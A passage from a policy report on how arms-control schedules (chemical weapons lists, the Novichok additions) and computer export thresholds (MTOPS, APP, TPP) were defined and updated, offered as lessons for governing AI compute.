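An AI consortium would be quite different. The convention allows a facility in each of its 193 member states. The OPCW (2024) counted 24 members that had declared facilities for Schedule 1 chemicals, including the smaller facilities. National governments approve and run these facilities, and the OPCW only inspects them. At Porton Down, for example, a military laboratory makes chemical agents with the British government's permission, and other countries rely on the inspectors and the one-tonne limit.

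The scale of the reserved work also differs. The convention reserves small-scale production and forbids large-scale production to everybody, including the reserved facility, whereas a consortium would reserve the largest training runs and leave the small ones to everyone else. Inspectors at Porton Down can check production against a ceiling, but the MAGIC proposal's compute limit would not cap the consortium itself. A tonne of nerve agent under inspection gives its owner little advantage over other countries. Sole control of the most capable AI could give an enormous advantage, so members would have far more to argue about than they do over Porton Down. In this respect, the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 remains the closer comparison.

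### Do the inspectors look in the right places?

The schedules also direct much of the inspection effort. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Sites that handle enough of a Schedule 2 chemical get an initial visit and then repeat visits. Inspectors decide how often to return according to the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts in store and how easily the plant could switch to weapons. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic chemicals, the OPCW picks sites at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site. A cap limits how many of these visits one country can receive in a year:

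$$I_{\max} = \min(3 + 0.05\,n,\ 20)$$

Here $n$ is the number of sites the country has declared in the two groups. A country with 40 sites can receive at most five inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 for a country with 340 sites and stays there for one with 1,000, where the average site would wait at least 50 years for a visit. The cap protects companies from disruption and stops the OPCW from spending its whole budget on a few large countries, but inspectors see the smallest share of sites in the countries with the biggest chemical industries.

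The thresholds have a similar weakness. They are set in tonnes, although a small plant that can change products quickly may be more useful to a weapons programme than a huge one that makes a single bulk chemical. The weights used to select sites at random for inspection do consider a site's characteristics, but only for sites above the threshold.

Inspectors also visit sites that make unscheduled organic chemicals, which accounted for four of the six routine inspections Britain received in 2023. At these sites and at Schedule 3 sites, inspectors aim in particular to confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical, and they may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A factory that made a new poison would break the treaty, but routine sampling isn't designed to find a substance that no schedule covers.

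Governments can respond to this in two ways. A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, which can cover unscheduled chemicals, according to the American commentary. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. Members can also add new poisons to the schedules. They first did this in 2019, 22 years after the convention came into force, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

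The ban applies to a toxic chemical however it is made, but the duty to declare a site for unscheduled organic chemicals covers only those "produced by synthesis". That wording fits a traditional chemical plant well. It is less clear whether it fits newer methods, such as using engineered microbes to make a compound in a fermentation tank, because Article II defines production but not synthesis. If it doesn't, a growing part of the industry could disappear from governments' declarations even though the ban would still apply to its products.

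The convention does provide for such changes. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* points out that the convention requires members to review scientific developments and gives them a Scientific Advisory Board to help. But the board can only advise, and it is up to the members to turn its advice into rules.

### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

The board's advice did lead to a decision on drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl. Doctors use many of them as painkillers or anaesthetics. Some police and security forces have been interested in spraying them to knock people out, and law enforcement is a permitted purpose under the convention. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type aerosol into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died.

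The International Committee of the Red Cross warned about such drugs in 2003. By 2018 it wanted the convention's members to limit police to riot control agents, according to slides by Dando (2020). These agents, such as tear gas, irritate the senses or briefly disable people, and the effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

The Scientific Advisory Board found that drugs acting on the central nervous system don't meet this definition. It also found that drugs with a good safety record in hospitals can have a very small safety margin when released as an aerosol. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for one patient, but an aerosol has to work fast and spreads unevenly through a room of people who react differently, so the amount that knocks out one person may kill another.

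On 1 December 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10, that aerosolised use of these drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW 2021). The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) relies on the general purpose criterion and adds no chemical to any schedule. It also notes that a device specifically designed to harm people by releasing such an aerosol would be a chemical weapon. Iran Watch's *Condition 10(C) Report*, an American compliance report, says that the United States led the effort partly out of concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive use.

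Listing the drugs would have been a clumsy way to reach the same result. If members had put fentanyl in Schedule 1, its makers would have come under the one-tonne limit and the rules on small facilities, even though hospitals' use of the drug was not the concern. A lighter schedule would have required declarations from drug companies without settling whether police could use the drugs. The decision instead applies to a particular use and does not restrict medicine. It covers only aerosols, which is less than the Red Cross wanted.

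Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision ran counter to the convention and didn't specify which chemicals it banned. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them used in farming and medicine, and expected the decision to have no political or practical consequences. The legal complaint resembles the one against the American reinterpretation of the missile guidelines, since in both cases the text stayed the same while its application changed. But the chemical decision has considerably more authority, because the convention's members adopted it by a vote in their own conference, while the United States reinterpreted the missile guidelines alone.

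The objection about missing names is weaker for the people who must obey the rule than for those who must check compliance. A police force doesn't need a list of 10,000 substances to know whether it is loading a sedative into a grenade. But an outside inspector who found a large stock of a common anaesthetic would have to work out whether it was meant for hospitals or for use on a crowd.

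## Chemical families and the 2019 Novichok additions

It is easier to check whether a chemical is on a list than to check what it is for, but a chemist who changes one small part of a listed molecule makes a different substance, which the list may not cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore included generic entries, each covering a whole family of chemicals. In 2018 somebody in England used a nerve agent that belonged to none of those families, and the convention's members had to decide how broadly to define new ones.

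### How one line covers thousands of chemicals

The first entry in Schedule 1 reads "O-Alkyl (≤ C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates". The last word names the core, an arrangement of atoms that every member of the family shares. The rest describes two positions on the core where members may differ. Each position holds an alkyl group, which is a chain of carbon and hydrogen atoms, often with branches. One position may hold any of four small alkyl groups, abbreviated Me, Et, n-Pr and i-Pr. The other may hold any alkyl group with up to ten carbon atoms, including those that form a ring.

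The entry then names sarin and soman, but only as examples. According to the OPCW's *"Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition of the schedules, every combination of the groups in brackets counts as listed unless the schedule explicitly exempts it.

Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, counts 879 alkyl groups with one to ten carbon atoms, excluding rings. With four choices at the other position, a single entry covers 4 × 879 = 3,516 chemicals, and far more if rings are included. Tang, Timperley and Forman (2018), in *The Chemical Universe*, a set of slides explaining the schedules to diplomats, put the combined total for the first three families of Schedule 1 at more than 1.3 million chemicals. The largest family, in Schedule 2, has no upper limit on the number of chemicals it covers.

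Chemists have made very few of these. In 2018, only about 32,000 scheduled chemicals had a registry number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) assigns once a substance appears in a paper or patent. Member states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals to the OPCW from 1997 to the end of 2023, according to a description of the *Handbook on Chemicals* by India's National Authority CWC. When somebody makes a new member of a family, the entry already covers it, so no committee has to meet.

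Two chemists who know a molecule's structure should also agree on whether it fits a generic entry, even if they disagree about how dangerous it is. AI models have no feature comparable to molecular structure. Models with the same architecture can differ enormously in what they can do, so a description of the architecture would not identify the dangerous ones.

### Too broad and too narrow

Listing chemicals by family works because chemicals with similar structures might have similar effects, as an OPCW guide to the schedules explains. This is only a rule of thumb, so any family will include some harmless members. The schedules can exempt these by name, as they do for the pesticide fonofos in the largest Schedule 2 family and for two compounds in another. But drafters can exempt a harmless member only if somebody knows about it and argues for the exemption, and most members haven't been made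 yet.

How much harm this does depends on what the schedule requires. Tang and colleagues list fire retardants, pesticides and ingredients for medicines among the uses of Schedule 2 chemicals. Manufacturers can operate with an unlimited family in Schedule 2, but they could not if it were in Schedule 1, which limits each country to one tonne.

An entry can also miss a chemical that belongs on the list. The first family stops at ten carbon atoms, and Tang and colleagues ask on one of their slides, "Why stop at C10?" Any other cutoff would raise the same question. Some copies of the schedules print < where the treaty has ≤. That error would remove more than half of those 3,516 chemicals, because most of the possible groups have exactly ten carbon atoms. Changing a molecule's core also takes it out of the family, however similar its effects.

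### Software that reads the list

Export papers usually identify a chemical by name, perhaps with a registry number, rather than by its molecular structure, and a customs officer has to compare them with several control lists by hand. One chemical can have many names, and nobody can print every name in a family of a million chemicals. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board warns against relying on registry numbers alone, partly because variants of one chemical that differ only in their isotopes, or in how their atoms are arranged in space, can have different numbers or none. The board wants all such variants in the same schedule as the parent chemical.

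Costanzi (2021), in *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare*, proposed software to do the comparison. The user enters a name or registry number, and the program converts it into a structure and checks whether that structure matches any entry in a database of control lists. Costanzi suggested starting from similar commercial software already developed for drug control.

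Costanzi's group at American University built a prototype with the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University. Canada paid for it, and the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* reports that Canada's defence research agency tested it in 2022. The intended users include border guards and police, as well as chemical companies, which have to check whether a product is on a list before they ship it. Costanzi has since released a web application called CMF-CW, which American University describes as simple to use but "chemically and technically nontrivial" underneath.

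Such software could change how governments write the lists, which until now could be only as general as officers at the border could handle. The Australia Group, an informal club of countries that coordinate their exports of chemical and biological goods, lists each weapons precursor individually. Costanzi (2023) attributes this to practical reasons and argues that the software would let export officers handle chemical families as well.

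Kelle agrees that officials without chemistry training need help, but points out that the convention's members have not agreed on how to test and approve such a tool. The tool also relies on accurate paperwork, so if the exporter has put a false name on the drum, the officer needs a laboratory to identify the chemical.

### Decades off the list

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a loose name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed. They feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. The schedules therefore left Novichoks out when the convention opened for signature in 1993.

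Some fifteen years later Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme turned whistleblower, published structures in a memoir. The Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 but could not verify any of it. The published structures conflicted, and nobody could show which, if any, Soviet laboratories had made. Russia has consistently denied researching or producing the agents.

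On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. On 30 June, in the nearby town of Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent. She died on 8 July.

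The attack still broke the convention under the general purpose criterion. But the convention had not required anyone to declare a laboratory that made such agents. Kelle reports that in 2018 the OPCW's experts could find no verifiable information on the agents' toxicity, on medical treatment, or on suitable protective equipment and detection methods.

### Two proposals for new entries

Guatemala suggested changing the schedules in April 2018, and Russia asked the OPCW's Director-General that month to draft a change. Neither used the formal procedure, which starts only when a member submits a proposal. On 16 October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal to add two broad families of chemicals, one of which contains the agent that diplomats and researchers link to the Salisbury poisoning. Russia submitted five proposals on 29 November.

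The sponsors disagreed about how general the entries should be. Each family in the joint proposal has four positions that can vary. Two of them can hold any of the 879 groups or a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two form a pair whose order doesn't matter. Kelle multiplies these together:

$$880 \times 880 \times \frac{879 \times 880}{2} \approx 3 \times 10^{11}$$

That is about 300 billion structures per family, or an unlimited number once rings and salts are counted. Russia's versions of the same two families allowed only the smallest groups and covered seven chemicals in all.

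Russia objected that such broad families might include chemicals of relatively low toxicity and that two families might not be enough. Both points were reasonable, although academic researchers made the second one about the Russian proposals too. But Costanzi and Koblentz write that the Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichok agents, so an overly broad entry would harm hardly anyone. By contrast, a consortium that defined the AI training reserved to it too broadly would shut out many legitimate users.

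Of the other three Russian proposals, one covered a single Novichok compound that Mirzayanov had described. Another covered two families of carbamates, an unrelated class that the United States studied as chemical warfare agents during the Cold War but never developed into weapons. The fifth proposal covered a group of chemicals that some sources had described as alternative Novichoks.

### How members change the schedules

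Article XV of the convention makes the main text very hard to amend. A special conference must adopt the amendment by a majority of all members with no votes against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. Administrative and technical changes to the annexes go through a quicker procedure, and the article puts all changes to the schedules in this category, even politically contentious ones.

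| Step | What the article requires | Joint proposal | Russian proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any member sends a text to the Director-General, who circulates it | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Evaluation | The Director-General assesses the consequences within 60 days of receiving the text | 14 December 2018: no obstacle | 29 January 2019: the fifth group does not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1 |
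| Recommendation | The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the text | 14 January 2019: adopt, by consensus, with Russia dissociating itself | 25 February 2019: reject, by vote |
| Objection period | The recommendation becomes final unless a member objects within 90 days | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 | Burundi objected on 9 April 2019 |
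| Conference | If a member objects, all the members decide at their next regular session | Adopted on 27 November 2019 | Adopted on 27 November 2019 without the fifth group |
| Entry into force | 180 days after the Director-General notifies members, unless they choose another period | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

If no member objects, a proposal is adopted without a vote. A single objection sends it to the full Conference, which can still adopt it because matters of substance need only a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. In the missile regime, by contrast, any one of the 35 members can block a change permanently.

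An adopted change to the schedules binds every member, including any that opposed it. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that no government has to ratify such a change.

The procedure is still slow. Without an objection, the three longest steps take 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days. With the objections, the joint proposal took 600 days to enter into force, more than two years after the attack in Salisbury. The extra eight months probably mattered little for a treaty about substances that states had left off the list since 1993, but such a delay would matter more for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

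Much of the bargaining took place between April and November 2019. Russia wanted to merge the two sets of proposals into one compromise text, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth group, which had no prospect of support after the Director-General's evaluation. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, reports that the Conference then adopted both proposals within seconds, with one fall of the gavel. Nobody asked to speak, and the delegates applauded.

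The states agreed on the new entries despite disagreeing on other matters. The next day the same Conference had to vote on its budget, which passed by 106 to 19, with Russia against. The wording of the entries may have helped the states agree. Kelle notes that the word "Novichok" does not appear in the schedules, so Russia could accept the entries without admitting that it had made such agents. Each side also got most of its own text onto the list.

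### What the new entries cover

The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) merges the two decisions into four entries, numbered 13 to 16. Entries 13 and 14 are the broad families from the joint proposal, and they cover Russia's seven chemicals, some of which appear as examples. Entry 15 is the single Novichok compound from the Russian list, and entry 16 contains the two carbamate families.

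Kelle points out that part of entry 13 and the compound in entry 15 already fell within the huge Schedule 2 family meant to cover precursors. Their inclusion there was accidental, and it carried lighter duties than Schedule 1. Under the convention's rules, a chemical that fits both schedules now counts as Schedule 1.

The new entries also show why registry numbers are a poor guide. The decisions that members adopted, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), list no known registry number for any of the Novichok examples. The OPCW had obtained the numbers by the time it issued the consolidated text on 23 December, but until then a search by number would have found none of these chemicals.

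The 2019 additions included neither Russia's fifth group nor any new precursors. Entry 15 covers only one compound. In April 2020, before the changes took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this left a loophole for close variants. They recommended listing the whole family of compounds around entry 15, another Novichok family that neither proposal had covered, and more carbamates.

In August 2020, little more than two months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found another unscheduled nerve agent, whose structure combined features of several chemicals on the new list. The agent appears to have come from the part of the Novichok group that Costanzi and Koblentz had wanted to add, so broader entries would probably have covered it. Kelle concludes more generally that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated,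 will ever be complete".

Listing the agent would not have identified who used it. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia to clarify what had happened. Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address their concerns.

### Does a list help the wrong people?

Governments that kept quiet about Novichoks had a serious reason, since a public list shows everyone which chemicals experts consider dangerous enough to ban. An official entry is also more credible than a rumour. Before 2018 the published structures contradicted one another, so someone looking for a weapon could not know which to believe. Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals* quotes Koblentz on another fear, that listing the agents would force governments to regulate their ingredients as well. That could have burdened the chemical industry and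 given enemies a hint about how the agents are made.

But an entry in the schedules defines chemicals without explaining how to make them. How much it reveals depends partly on how broad it is. A family of 300 billion structures hardly narrows the search, and the examples in the joint proposal had not appeared in the open literature as Novichoks. A short list of specific chemicals reveals more about what its drafters had in mind. Broad entries therefore reveal less than narrow ones, as well as covering more chemicals.

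Silence about the agents also did harm, which grew over time. It was defensible in 1993 because few people outside government knew about them. After Mirzayanov's book, silence protected much less, though it still left uncertainty about which structures were real. It also kept the agents out of declarations and inspections, and left the OPCW without reference data when it had to identify one. The OPCW has since added data on the new chemicals to its central database, and scientists have published studies on how to detect them and break them down. Some of that research might also help an attacker, but most countries need it to protect their own people.

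An earlier listing would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack, since a government willing to poison someone abroad would hardly have declared the laboratory. But it could have given inspectors a legal reason to ask about places such as Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the work on Novichoks began in the 1970s. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute there. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia did so before 7 June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new entries.

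## Performance limits for exported computers

Since the Cold War, governments have used limits on computer speed to decide which computers need an export licence. They have had to keep raising these limits, which can be out of date within two or three years. A list of poisons goes out of date more slowly, because a poison such as sarin is as deadly now as when German chemists discovered it in 1938. The best-known computer limit belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group for arms and dual-use goods.

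### The Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which Western governments set up in 1949 to keep technology from the Soviet bloc. Members could block one another's exports. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on whom the controls should target, and 33 states founded the Arrangement in 1996. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 members, including Russia but not China.

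McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for the US Congress, that members cannot overturn each other's licensing decisions, and that no rule stops one member from selling what another has just refused to sell. Members must tell each other about certain sales and refusals.

The dual-use list has two stricter tiers, a Sensitive List and, within that, a Very Sensitive List. National lists can show the tier beside each entry, as the UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) does with the codes WS and WVS. When members refuse to sell a Sensitive item, they report the refusal within 60 days.

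Under the Arrangement's selection criteria, a dual-use item belongs on the list if it is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. The stricter tiers are for items more closely tied to advanced capabilities. Members should also consider whether they can control the item's export effectively and describe it clearly and objectively, whether countries outside the group already sell it, and whether another regime already covers it. They can therefore drop a computer from control simply because it is widely available, even if it is useful to an army.

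### Consensus since 2022

Members revise the lists every year by consensus, so Russia must agree to any change. Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been the country many members most want to keep technology from. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that members still made incremental updates but that a Russian veto blocked several additions.

Groups of members have adopted some of the blocked controls on their own. In September 2024 the United States imposed export controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for countries with equivalent rules. The European Commission added items to the EU list in 2025. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes this as the Commission's first such step without international consensus since Russia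 invaded Ukraine. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), a further EU update in September 2026 covers some advanced computing chips, though the Council and the European Parliament had two months to examine it before it could take effect.

At their plenary in December 2025, members changed entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, among others. They removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The chair's statement does not mention computers. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome seems to have appeared by early that month.

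When members can't agree on changes, new technologies stay uncontrolled, at least by the Arrangement, but existing computer speed limits get stricter every year as ordinary computers become fast enough to exceed them. Russia, as a buyer, has reason to block additions to the list and to welcome a higher computer limit.

### Thirty years of rising limits

By the early 1990s governments were setting these limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated the figure from a computer's design, without running a program on it. In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence for exports above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. The Arrangement's limit was 6,500 MTOPS when members began a long series of increases.

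| New limit | Members agreed | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 MTOPS | December 2000 | March 2002 |
| 190,000 MTOPS | December 2002 | December 2003 |
| 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), a new measure | December 2005 | April 2006 |
| 1.5 WT | December 2009 | 2011 |
| 3 WT | December 2011 | 2012 |
| 8 WT | December 2013 | 2014 |
| 12.5 WT | December 2015 | 2016 |
| 16 WT | December 2016 | 2017 |
| 29 WT | December 2017 | 2018 |
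| 70 WT | By 2023 | Not traced here |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) put the first of these increases into American law. The bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003), put the second into law. The present figure is 70 WT, according to the list of the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, which last amended that line in 2023.

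American exporters had to wait fifteen months for the first increase and a year for the second. Part of the delay came from a 1997 law that required the President to send Congress a justification and then wait, at first six months and later 60 days, before raising the limit. Even with the shorter notice period, Bureau of Industry and Security records show that the President's report on the December 2009 increase did not reach Congress until February 2011.

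The yearly growth rate $g$ between a limit $L_1$ and a limit $L_2$ that came $t$ years later is:

$$g = \left(\frac{L_2}{L_1}\right)^{1/t} - 1$$

The American limit grew from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 MTOPS at the end of 2003, or about 87 percent a year. The Arrangement's limit grew from 0.75 WT at the end of 2005 to 70 WT at the start of 2023, or about 31 percent a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

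The two series can't be joined exactly because their units count different operations, but the switch clearly raised the limit by a large amount. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a popular server with 32 processors scored 190,000 MTOPS, while reaching 0.75 WT would have taken hundreds of the processors then on sale.

### Why MTOPS stopped working

By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have exceeded the limit that American exporters faced until March 2002.

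Clusters did more lasting damage to the limits. A cluster is a set of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network. A buyer can link machines that each fall below the limit into a cluster well above it. A US House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this. Licensing officers see only separate sales of legal machines, so they can't add them up the way chemical inspectors can add up the output of all the plants on one site.

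The formula also gave misleading rankings. Officials explained that it counted short, low-precision operations, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large numbers for sound and video (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). This could overstate a machine's ability to do scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula undervalued vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. These machines were expensive, and the government considered them the most important for national security.

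Researchers had pointed out most of this by 1995, in a study for the Commerce and Defense departments in which they called MTOPS a poor basis for control. Congressional auditors at GAO later added that MTOPS ignored memory and the connections between processors. They considered counting processors instead, but found no agreed definition of a processor. A CSIS commission thought no parameter would work and wanted the controls abolished. In January 2001 President Clinton also supported ending them for lack of a meaningful standard, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. Some officials and analysts preferred an imperfect measure to none, and the limit stayed in force for another five years.

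### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that most scientific simulation needs:

$$\text{APP} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i R_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of processors, $R_i$ is the peak speed of processor $i$ in trillions of 64-bit operations per second, and $W_i$ is its weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The Bureau of Industry and Security called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how much less ordinary processors achieved across a range of programs. It based the limit of 0.75 WT partly on the Defense and Energy departments' computers and the Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest machines.

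This change fixed the ranking but did little about clusters. The list covers assemblies that a manufacturer specially designed to combine processors into a machine above the limit, but it can't cover every ordinary server and network cable that would do the same job.

The measure is still in use. AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors so that exporters can look them up. For AI, though, the measure has become nearly useless. Nvidia rates its H200, an AI chip from 2024, at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives:

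$$0.3 \times 67 \approx 20 \text{ WT}$$

Three H200s in one computer stay below 70 WT, and four exceed it. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuitry from its newer B300 chip and used the space for AI work. The B300 performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 0.4 WT. A computer would need roughly 180 of them to pass the limit, although each trains models much faster than an H200.

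### American limits on AI chips

The United States wrote its own measure for AI chips in October 2022, without waiting for the Arrangement. Officials now call it total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{speed} \times \text{bit length}$$

An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, which gives almost the same score. If the scores at different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

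The 2022 rule required a licence for China if a chip scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Both figures were at or just below those of Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training. The second condition made some technical sense, since chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly. But because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by reducing only the link speed. It cut that to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

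In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) presents the redesign partly as a simplification, after one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand the original. The Bureau disagreed but changed the chip entry to make the calculation easier. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries.

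A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, the government added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence if its TPP was at least 1,600. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips.

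| Chip | Link speed, gigabytes per second | TPP | Performance density | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,840 | 19.5 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,840 | 19.5 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new limits, and its TPP was 32 points below the lower band. The rule had some effect, since the chip was far slower than an H100 at training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, and neither TPP nor density measures memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence anyway, and that summer the government agreed to grant some licences.

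Nvidia did not break the law with any of these chips. The BrahMos missile with its 290-kilometre range is a similar case, except that a chip company can release a new design within months. Honest companies can use an exact limit to check what they may sell, and also to design products that fall just within it. The United States could at least respond within about a year, because it needed no other country's consent. It could also act without much warning. When companies asked for more time before new rules took effect, the Bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

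### The position in late 2026

In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy without changing the TPP threshold at which a chip needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed, though at a much higher level of performance.

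The exporter must also meet several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so the government no longer has to rely on the manufacturer's figures alone.

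By then a Chinese company could rent chips over the internet from a data centre in another country instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also rescinds an unenforced 2025 framework that would have controlled worldwide exports of chips and some AI model weights.

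*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for a significant amount at a total of 12 million TPP, or about 757 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, these chips could perform $10^{24}$ operations, the limit proposed for MAGIC in 2023, in under six weeks. They would need more than a century to reach Forethought's $10^{27}$.

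The threshold applies to the sum across linked data centres, which handles the old problem of clusters more directly than APP did. Somebody still has to decide which data centres are linked, based on whether they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether regulators might count them together, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The government also has to find out who ultimately owns the customer, which it didn't need to know to calculate MTOPS.

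### Updating, or following the market?

The computer industry and its supporters in government have defended each increase as a way to keep the limit up to date. If foreign firms sell equivalent machines, or buyers can assemble them from desktop parts, a licence requirement costs American companies sales without stopping anyone from getting such machines. An outdated limit also wastes officials' time. In January 2002 the government had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, and some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

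Companies also argued that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American technology ahead. The argument was plausible in general but weak for the countries in dispute. McLoughlin and Fergusson calculated that China bought only about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components in 2004.

Critics replied that the government was basing its security policy on what people could buy. GAO found that the Clinton administration had justified its increases to the limits by citing availability rather than assessments of national security. The administration had not clearly identified which military uses it wanted to prevent at each level of performance, and it had not defined "widely available" or "controllable."

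The figures support the critics' account of how governments chose the limits. In 2002 the United States raised one of its licensing thresholds to 190,000 MTOPS, the score of that popular 32-processor server, and the Arrangement adopted the same figure later that year. In 2005 members set a lower limit of 0.04 WT for computer software and technology after chipmakers forecast what they would produce by the end of 2007, including a chip that scored 0.0384. The 2026 chip rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips it allows, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the new limit.

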